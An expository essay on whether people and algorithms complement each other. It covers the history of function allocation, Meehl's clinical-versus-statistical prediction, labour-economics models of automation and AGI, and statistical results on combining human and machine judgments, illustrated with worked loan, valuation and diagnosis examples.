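# Human and machine intelligence as complements in work, and the limits of algorithmic decisions

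## What it means for people and machines to complement each other

Human–machine complementarity is the idea that people and machines do better together than apart, because each is strong where the other is weak. Engineers have worked with some version of it since the early 1950s, when they had to decide which parts of air traffic control to leave to people. Economists now use it in arguments about wages and jobs, and computer scientists in arguments about whether a doctor, judge or loan officer should be able to overrule a computer's recommendation. These groups often mean different things by the term, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion about artificial intelligence (AI) at work.

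### Two meanings of one word

In economics, a machine complements a worker if it raises the value of the worker's labour, and substitutes for the worker if it lowers that value. A van complements a courier, who can deliver far more parcels in an hour with it than on foot. A ticket machine substitutes for a ticket clerk, and is also a case of automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person did. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, give a more general definition, which is also based on value rather than accuracy: two resources are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable.

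Computer scientists usually ask about performance instead, and they use two standards. Augmentation means that a person with a machine performs better than the same person without it. Using a phone to add up a long restaurant bill counts, because people get the total right more often than they do in their heads, even though the phone does all the arithmetic. Synergy is harder to reach, because the person and the machine together must perform better than either alone. A driver with a satnav can reach it when the satnav has traffic data for the whole city and the driver can see that the road ahead is flooded. Together they get there sooner than a driver without a satnav or a car that follows the satnav's route regardless.

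The formal version is short. Write L(person), L(machine) and L(team) for the average error that each makes on the same set of cases. There is synergy if

L(team) < min{L(person), L(machine)}.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call this condition "complementarity", as many papers do. "Synergy" is the safer word because it avoids confusion with complements in the economic sense. They also list the condition's limitations. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a bad program can satisfy it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. Checking it requires the right answers, which nobody has when the decision is made. It also ignores the size of the gain, the time and effort required to achieve it, and the possibility that errors rise for one group of people while the average falls.

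A person and a machine can be complements in the economic sense without being complements in the statistical sense, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an insurer's claims handlers each settle 20 claims a day and get 80 per cent of them right. The insurer buys software that would get 92 per cent right by itself. Using it, each handler settles 40 claims a day and gets 88 per cent right. This is augmentation without synergy, because the handlers do better with the software than without it, but their changes make its output worse. If the law or the customers require a person for every claim, however, the insurer cannot replace the handlers, who now settle twice as many claims an hour as before. They may well earn more, provided that enough claims come in.

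Suppose the handler and the software together get 95 per cent of claims right, more than either does alone, and the software lets each handler settle twice as many claims. If 2,000 claims arrive each day however fast the insurer settles them, it needs 50 handlers instead of 100, and competition from the other 50 lowers the pay that those who remain can ask for. The handler and software have synergy, but the software is also a substitute for handlers. Whether pay rises or falls depends on how demand responds and which of the worker's tasks the machine takes over, and neither has much to do with whether the worker or the machine is more accurate.

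An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or case that a computer system makes, or recommends for a person to approve. A bank's system makes one when it refuses a credit card application. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop such a decision, as when a bank employee can reopen the refused application. An override is a departure from the system's decision or recommendation, such as granting the card after the system refused it. Whether human oversight produces synergy depends on how good the overrides are.

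### From the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

The first well-known attempt to say who should do what appeared in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control by ten researchers under the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines do better, which engineers came to know as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the original. In slightly shortened form it runs:

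| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
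| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Read literally, Fitts's list is a rule for giving each task to people or machines, whichever does it better. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a rough theory that captures the main pattern in what engineers automate. Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than many of their readers, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. Some of the human strengths on the list are now outdated, most obviously long-term information storage.

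More fundamentally, critics of the list objected that comparing a person with a machine on a task means describing the task exactly, and once it is described exactly, an engineer can probably build a machine to do it. Fitts conceded this in 1962. People are then left with whatever nobody yet understands well enough to specify. Others, including the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, denied that people and machines have fixed strengths. They argued that a new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at, often in ways nobody planned.

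Judgement was the last item in the human column, and its place there was soon challenged. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what a patient, student or prisoner would do. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of the case in their head; in statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts according to how similar cases turned out. Many psychologists thought using the formula was illegitimate in principle. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, held that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Meehl took the objection seriously, but he also reviewed the evidence, then about twenty studies, and found that it strongly favoured the formula.

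Later research has seldom found that experts predict better than statistical methods. Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock summarises in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a review of 136 studies, of which at most 5 per cent favoured the clinician. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, judged that Meehl's conclusion "has stood up extremely well".

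Meehl allowed for an exception, which has become the standard argument for keeping a person involved. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, so any sensible person would discard its prediction. The broken leg is contextual information, a fact about the case that the person knows but the algorithm lacks.

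It is hard to tell real exceptions, or "broken legs", from hunches. On a yes-or-no prediction, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrides. A reviewer who sees a special circumstance in every other file will fall far short of that. According to Pollock, counsellors in one of the studies in Meehl's book saw the formula's prediction before making their own and still did worse than the formula, though they could have matched it by copying its predictions.

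In Meehl's comparison, the person and the formula compete to make the same decision. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and pioneer of interactive computing, proposed a closer partnership. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He admitted that a sample of one proved little, but concluded that computers should take over this clerical work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability, he noted, is often too large to neglect. Meehl's broken leg is one such situation, and in Licklider's partnership a person is always available to deal with it.

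Licklider was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he defended symbiosis between people and computers as the best use of the time before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be able to do much military thinking alone by about 1980. Licklider calculated that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

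He also described a worse arrangement, in which designers try to automate everything, fall short, and keep people on for the functions that proved infeasible to automate. Two decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people in that position, mainly process plant operators and, to a lesser extent, pilots. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator has to take over when the automatic system fails, but manual skill and knowledge of the process both decay without use, so after months of watching, the operator may be a beginner. The takeover also comes when something unusual has gone wrong and the work calls for more than ordinary skill.

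Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lack a standard for judging when the system has decided badly, since the plant installed it because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge thought the monitoring task impossible as it stood. She cites one study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

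She recommended a spell of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that reach their decisions by steps a person can follow, even where a faster method exists. She argued from a few studies and cases and did not measure how often oversight fails, but her argument bears directly on Licklider's division of labour. If people are there to handle the improbable cases, keeping them able to do so costs money, and the cost grows as the machine improves and those cases become rarer.

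### Chess, and whether synergy lasts

Chess lets us compare people, machines and mixed teams because all three have played it under nearly the same rules, with clear results. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he tried playing with a computer. In León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC with a chess program beside the board. Kasparov recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thought the machines had wiped out his advantage in calculating tactics. In economic terms, the program was a substitute for the skill that had set him apart, whether or not it improved the games.

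The best-known evidence of synergy comes from 2005, when the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Mixed teams dominated even the strongest machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The surprise winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once, and Kasparov credited their victory to a better process for directing the machines. This is only one tournament, and the account comes from Kasparov, who invented this kind of chess, but the results suggest that a person could still add something to a chess program at the time.

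Krakowski and colleagues have much more data. They took every official tournament up to 2017 in which players used engines, identified 112 of the players, and compared their results in ordinary chess, "centaur" chess and engine chess. In centaur chess, both sides may consult an engine during the game. In engine chess, the program picks the moves and the human only selects, tunes and manages it. In ordinary chess, a player one standard deviation stronger (about 183 Elo rating points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. This advantage almost disappeared in the other two formats. Results there depended instead on skill at working with engines, which was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess.

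So people still mattered in 2017, though for a different ability. These data cannot show whether they improved on the engine's own moves, because centaurs played centaurs and engines played engines, but there are reasons to doubt it. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games, which leaves progressively less room to gain an edge. The players' average rating was a little above 1,800, and their engines' was 3,155. The human and machine scales are only roughly comparable, but by the usual Elo formula a gap of that size gives the weaker side about one point in 2,400 games. A much weaker partner can still help by spotting the stronger one's mistakes, but the average entrant seems unlikely to do that move by move, and engines have become stronger since. The synergy of 2005 depended on weaknesses in the engines that a person could see,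 and programmers have had good reason to remove them.

### The claims at issue

Advocates of human–machine partnership draw on this history for three claims, which need different evidence.

The broadest claim is that people and machines complement each other in work, so AI will on the whole raise the value of human labour. Data on pay, hiring and output per worker are evidence about this, while laboratory results about accuracy are at most indirect evidence, as the case of the claims handlers shows.

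The claim that human review improves algorithmic decisions needs its own test. This means comparing the reviewed decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone, and counting the errors that reviewers introduced as well as those they caught. Meehl's finding that statistical predictions usually matched or beat clinicians' judgments gives some reason to doubt that review helps. But it could help when the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, as in Meehl's example of a broken leg that keeps someone from a predicted trip to the movies.

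Finally, many of the same advocates hold that the public needs to understand what algorithms cannot do. An applicant refused by a bank's system can hardly contest the decision without some idea of how such systems go wrong. An employee who reviews refusals needs the same knowledge to distinguish a relevant fact the system missed from a hunch. The advocates' claim holds only if people lack this understanding now and would act differently once they had it.

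## Economic theory: when a machine raises or lowers the value of human work

Advocates who expect AI to raise the value of human labour are claiming that employers will demand more labour, or pay more for it, once they have the machines. In standard economic models this seems to follow almost automatically, because they treat a new machine as making workers or capital more productive at every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from individual tasks instead. In their model, a machine can raise output while reducing the demand for labour.

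### Tasks, displacement and new work

To make a shirt, someone or something has to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts and sell the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange all such tasks on a scale from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the top. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I upwards. A new task for people moves N upwards, and an old task drops off the bottom. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, workers' share of income is just N − I. The total that employers pay for labour is then

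wage bill = value added × labour share.

The wage bill is value added multiplied by the labour share, and automation affects both. It shifts tasks from people to capital, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises value added and so the demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). If people do 60 of 100 equal tasks and machines take over six of them, the labour share falls from 60 to 54 per cent, so the wage bill grows only if value added rises by more than 11 per cent.

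How much a machine raises demand for labour depends on how much money it saves. A machine that does $20 worth of labour for $2 saves $18, while one that does it for $19 displaces the same worker and saves only $1. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so technologies" and offer automated customer service as an example. On this view, a machine that is slightly cheaper than a worker threatens wages more than one that is much cheaper. The same machine also raises labour demand more where workers are scarce and expensive, which may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

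New tasks for workers have offset automation, which would otherwise have kept reducing labour's share of income since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose, because activity moved into industry, which was already more labour-intensive, and new factory jobs raised labour's share of industrial income from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

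Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement cut it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. Growth in the wage bill per head dropped from 2.5 to 1.33 per cent a year, though slower productivity growth accounts for more of that drop than the change in tasks does.

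To get these figures, they take the change in each industry's labour share, subtract what wages and the cost of capital would explain, and count any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as new tasks. This is sound if markets are competitive. If employers gained bargaining power after 1987, they would be counting some of the resulting fall in labour's share as automation.

### A case that used to take an hour

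The productivity effect depends on customers, and an invented example shows how much. A caseworker spends 45 minutes analysing each case and 15 minutes interviewing the person concerned. AI then takes over the analysis at no cost, so an hour that used to produce one finished case produces four. Suppose that wages are the only cost, that the hourly wage stays fixed, and that competition brings the price down in step, to a quarter of what it was. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price: at e = 1, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1 per cent. Customers now order 4^e times as many cases, each of which needs a quarter of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of

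4^e ÷ 4 = 4^(e − 1).

| Price elasticity e | Cases ordered | Caseworkers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as many | half as many |
| 1 | four times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | eight times as many | twice as many |

The same software halves the workforce in one market and doubles it in another. These results rest on the generous assumption that the price falls by 75 per cent. If wages make up only 40 per cent of the price, and rent and other costs stay the same, the price falls by 30 per cent. Employment then falls by 57 per cent at e = 1.5, and it would take an elasticity of nearly 3.9 to keep everyone in work.

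If the job takes years to learn, the number of caseworkers can't change quickly, so their pay changes instead. They finish four times as many cases, the price falls until customers buy them all, and revenue per worker changes by a factor of 4^(1 − 1/e). It falls to a quarter of its original level when e = 0.5, stays the same when e = 1 and rises by 59 per cent when e = 1.5.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

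However, the job may no longer take years to learn if the analysis was the part that took years. Autor and Thompson (2025) build a theory on this point in *Expertise*. They assume that anyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, and that people who can do a hard task can do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

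If a machine does the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. They produce more, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it does the hard tasks, many more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. For the caseworkers, an elasticity of 1.5 could mean twice as many jobs at a lower wage if almost anyone can do the interviews. If the interviews are the hard part, as they might be in child protection, pay should rise.

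Autor and Thompson's main example is two clerical occupations that computers changed heavily. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost price calculations and checks against specifications, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| United States | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
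|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. To measure expertise without judging each task themselves, they scored the words in official job descriptions, counting a word as expert if it is rare and belongs to a predictable field such as plumbing or ornithology. The employment result is less secure because their model assumes a demand elasticity above one. They concede that there may be fewer accounting clerks because customers needed only so much bookkeeping, though limited demand alone would not explain why the clerks' pay rose.

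The theory also limits what researchers can learn from AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up. Both kinds of clerk were highly exposed to computers, but their pay moved in opposite directions. Autor (2026) warns in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides for MIT students, that exposure alone is not enough to tell whether pay will rise or fall.

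### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) combine the two theories. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort new technology into five kinds.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
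| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, which lets a technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
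| New-task-creating: people get work that did not exist | Computer networks and fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Up |

Labour-augmenting technology is close to what most people mean by augmentation, but it doesn't guarantee that workers benefit. An electrician who wires a building in half the time, like the caseworker, may earn less if the price of wiring falls faster than orders grow. Only new tasks are "unambiguously pro-worker" in this scheme, because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so no existing group of workers has its skills devalued. New tasks have a large effect over time. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

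Acemoglu and colleagues qualify "unambiguously" in two ways. First, Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the skills were easy to acquire and the pay was low. Second, new work may not go to the people whose jobs were automated. After 1980, automation mainly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

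Their main example is a set of three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 US workers and median pay of $79,000. The Automator directs a worker through cameras and sensors on a hard hat, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Airlines would stop paying for certified skill, and mechanics' wages would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. It lets mechanics take on rarer faults, but it is partly expertise-levelling because it also lets juniors compete with seniors for difficult work. The third tool, Liftoff, retrains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Only Liftoff counts as purely pro-worker, because there are almost no spacecraft mechanics for the newcomers to undercut. They admit that such cases are rare, and that in a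 few years the newcomers will be incumbents who may resent the next version.

### Whether anyone can steer

If some technologies are better for workers than others, governments might try to encourage those. In a 2022 essay, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described what he thought would happen if they didn't. He called it the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Machines that imitate people tend to replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and then political influence. He called this a trap because workers without that influence lack the means to demand a different kind of machine. He thought engineers, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. He also thought imitation was a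 modest ambition, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines.

Acemoglu and colleagues try to explain why the market would get this wrong. Their clearest reason concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a union or specialised knowledge gives them a claim on the firm's profits. Suppose such a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by using the machine, but the machine uses $25 of resources to free labour worth $20, so total output falls while profits rise. They also blame business models that developers have already built around selling automation, and a belief among developers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a person can, is the field's highest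 goal. Their nine proposals include more equal taxation of labour and machinery, public spending on AI tools for teachers and health workers, and legal protection for workers whose expertise firms use to train AI.

The argument about incentives is coherent, but the evidence that firms now build too little pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their own reading as informal and partly anecdotal. They write in the abstract of the Brookings Institution version that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version that the failures "may lead to underinvestment". Their case also depends on AI being too unreliable to act alone, and therefore more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, a premise that weakens as the systems improve.

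The economist Joshua Gans objects that "pro-worker AI" is not a usable category. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads capability and also makes it more valuable has opposing effects on pay. He points out that education is expertise-levelling too. Mass literacy wiped out the premium that scribes could charge, yet nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker. He also doesn't think anyone can tell in advance whether a tool will be pro-worker or expertise-levelling. Acemoglu and colleagues list an AI teaching aid as pro-worker, but if it lets more people teach well, it is expertise-levelling. Finally, he finds little connection between the market failures they identify and most of the nine policies they propose.

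The first objection is weaker than it looks, because capability can spread and still gain value if demand for it grows faster than supply, as happens when a new field opens. Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that levelling brings benefits as well as losers. The point about prediction is much harder to answer, and their own examples support it. They praise Empowerment Companion, an assistant that gives cleaners task prompts and checks the results by camera, and criticise Amazon Flex, an app that directs and dismisses delivery drivers. Yet they guess that the two differ little as technology and admit they cannot say which use employers will prefer. So whether a tool is pro-worker depends on who deploys it and why, and a government cannot tell that from the software. Noah Smith argues similarly on his blog, Noahpinion, that inventors failed to foresee what the last round of AI would do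 to jobs, so there is little reason to think they can design the next round to have a chosen effect.

This criticism applies less to some of the policies than to others. Taxing labour and machinery equally requires no forecast about any particular tool, and governments can create demand for new skills without choosing between technologies. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes how building American plants during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid, more expert jobs. At a Hamilton Project event on the proposals, Johnson and Autor urged policymakers to use "all levers available", though Autor also spoke of steering AI "modestly". If those levers include subsidising products chosen as pro-worker, Gans's objection applies fully.

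### If machines do every task better

So far people have kept some tasks because machines could not do them or could not do them cheaply enough. If machines become better at everything, the usual reassurance is comparative advantage, the principle behind trade between rich and poor countries. Suppose an hour of computing produces ten legal briefs or two home visits by a robot, and an hour of human labour produces one brief or one visit. The machine is better at both, but each visit by the robot means five fewer briefs, while each visit by a person means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense for people to do the visits while computing is scarce.

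This keeps people in work, but it also limits their pay. As computing grows, briefs become plentiful while visits stay scarce, so the price of a visit rises. Once a visit is worth more than five briefs, it becomes profitable to send machines on visits too, which stops the price from rising further. An hour of visiting then pays the price of five briefs, however many computers there are.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, proves a general version of this. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that computing grows without limit. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy or food; other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, he calls supplementary. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because otherwise a fixed human workforce would hold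 everything else back. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing, H is the computing it would take to replace the whole workforce, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and machines now add to each other instead of multiplying each other. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them, and a person in supplementary work earns less than that, since otherwise a machine would take the job. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

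Computers could take a while to far exceed the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the computers, although replacing a worker may take far more or far less computing than a brain does. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the human contribution too small to notice.

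Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI, because workers could always form a zone without it and produce what they did before. This result covers workers as a group, so some may still lose heavily, and it fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. If computing power limits automation, machines take over gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If know-how is the limit and computing power is plentiful, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay, and always does when it automates the last task that only they could do.

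Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would do so well. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing at all, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose when machines can do their most expert tasks. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also question whether computing will keep growing steadily. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013, and if computing stays expensive, people may remain the cheaper option for a long time.

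Other assumptions give the opposite result. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that Autor summarises, output depends on its weakest links. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. If some essential tasks always need people, labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, whereas in Restrepo's model it falls to zero. Both results follow from their premises, but further theory cannot show whether some essential tasks will always need people.

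Theory alone cannot predict the nearer future either. It cannot supply the elasticity of demand for casework or the rate at which new tasks will appear, or show whether AI will take over the part of a job that was hard to learn. Displacement and new work were in balance in the post-war decades, but nothing in the model guarantees that balance. All of these have to be estimated from records of pay, hiring and prices.

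## Statistical theory: when a person and an algorithm together judge better than either

Whether a person who reviews an algorithm's decisions makes them more accurate depends largely on error correlation, the degree to which the person and the algorithm make mistakes on the same cases. Forecasters worked out the simplest case of this problem, combining two forecasts of the same number, more than fifty years ago.

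### Two estimates of one number

Suppose a valuation program and a surveyor each estimate a house's sale price, and neither is too high or too low on average. The program's errors have a standard deviation of £10,000 and the surveyor's £15,000, so the program is clearly better. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, so when one overvalues a house, the other is somewhat more likely to overvalue it too.

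John Bates and Clive Granger showed in 1969 how to find the weighted average with the smallest error variance. Write σₘ and σₚ for the standard deviations of the machine's and the person's errors, and ρ for the correlation. The best weight on the machine is

w = (σₚ² − ρσₘσₚ) ÷ (σₘ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₘσₚ),

and the error variance of the combined estimate is

σₘ²σₚ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σₘ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₘσₚ).

Here the program gets a weight of 0.77 and the surveyor 0.23. The combined estimate has an error variance of about 0.87, against 1 for the program alone. The synergy is modest, with the typical error falling from £10,000 to about £9,300. A plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of about 1.04, which is worse than the program alone.

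| Error correlation | Best weight on the surveyor | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The surveyor adds nothing when the correlation equals σₘ/σₚ, which is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Above that, the formula gives the surveyor a negative weight and moves the estimate away from the surveyor's figure. In theory, this improves the estimate, because a surveyor's figure above the program's is then a sign that both are too high, but it is not what people usually mean by human review.

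The best weights depend on the two error variances and the correlation between the errors. In practice, people must estimate these from past cases, and the estimates are often poor. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review half a century of attempts to combine forecasts and find that plain averages are hard to beat, even though weighted ones should be better with enough data. Plain averaging is a good choice for a pool of forecasters of similar skill, but it is riskier for one person and one much better machine, as the surveyor example shows. Ideally the two would err on opposite sides of the truth, but Wang and colleagues note that this rarely happens, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information.

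### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining independent judgements can make a diagnosis much more reliable. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a program each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent, which might justify a risky treatment that one flag alone could not.

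The jump depends on the doctor and the program making their mistakes independently. If they had read the same scan and always flagged the same people, the second flag would leave the chance at 6.5 per cent. A doctor who overlooked this would treat a repeated opinion as confirmation. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several settings.

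Amin and colleagues model how seeing a machine's answer affects a person's judgment. They treat knowledge of a case as a large number of small clues, of which the person has some and the machine has some. They measure overlap as the share of the machine's clues that the person already had. If the person allows for the overlap, seeing the machine's answer never makes their judgment worse. A person who ignores it counts the shared clues twice, and whether the new clues make up for this depends on how many there are. Even a weak machine helps such a person when the overlap is below one half, but a weak machine makes their judgment worse when the overlap is above one half.

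Their formulas show that a person and a machine do better together only within narrow limits. The precision of a source is one divided by its error variance. Suppose background knowledge of such cases and the person's own evidence each have a precision of 1, and the person already has two thirds of the machine's clues. A machine with a precision below 0.67 then does harm. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the two together do better than either alone, and above that the machine does better alone. If the person has more than three quarters of the machine's clues, the two together do not do best at any level of machine precision.

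In this model, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better without the person, whatever the overlap. This result depends on the assumption that the person never learns to discount shared evidence. A person who discounts it properly always adds something. The model has not been fitted to any real workplace, so its thresholds are only illustrative. Its practical suggestion still seems sound: developers who want a useful assistant should train it to predict what people miss, because a machine that gets better at what people already know will score higher on a benchmark but may help them very little.

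### No safe rule for yes-or-no decisions

The average of two numerical estimates never has a larger squared error than the worse of the two. In the house example, the average has a squared error of 1.04, compared with 2.25 for the surveyor. But many decisions about people are yes or no, and this guarantee does not hold for them.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two parties who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a question is yes. Calibrated means that, among the cases to which a party gives 75 per cent, the answer is yes 75 per cent of the time. A rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or following the more confident party. They prove that any fixed rule of this kind is less accurate than the weaker party on some set of cases, unless it in effect always defers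 to the same party.

The method in their proof yields a small example. A bank has 18 loan applicants. A program and a loan officer each estimate the chance that each applicant will repay. The bank averages the two estimates and lends if the average is above 50 per cent.

| Applicants | Repay? | Program | Officer | Average | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% | Lend (wrong) |
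| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% | Lend |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 88% | Lend |
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% | Lend (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% | Lend |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% | Lend |

Both parties are calibrated. The officer, for instance, gives eight applicants a 75 per cent chance of repaying, and six of them repay. Each party alone would make three mistakes. The bank makes four, and it would make the same four if it followed the more confident party.

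A probability can be right on average and badly wrong once the other prediction is known. When the officer gives 75 per cent and the program gives 33 per cent, none of the applicants repays. Someone could discover this only by comparing both sets of predictions with whether the applicants repaid, because the officer's own record doesn't show it.

The theorem has one exception, complete certainty. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, no further information can change the answer, so following that party is always safe. Confidence of 95 per cent is not enough. Because of this exception, one party can decide every case while the other steps in only to correct an obvious mistake. Meehl's broken leg example is close to this.

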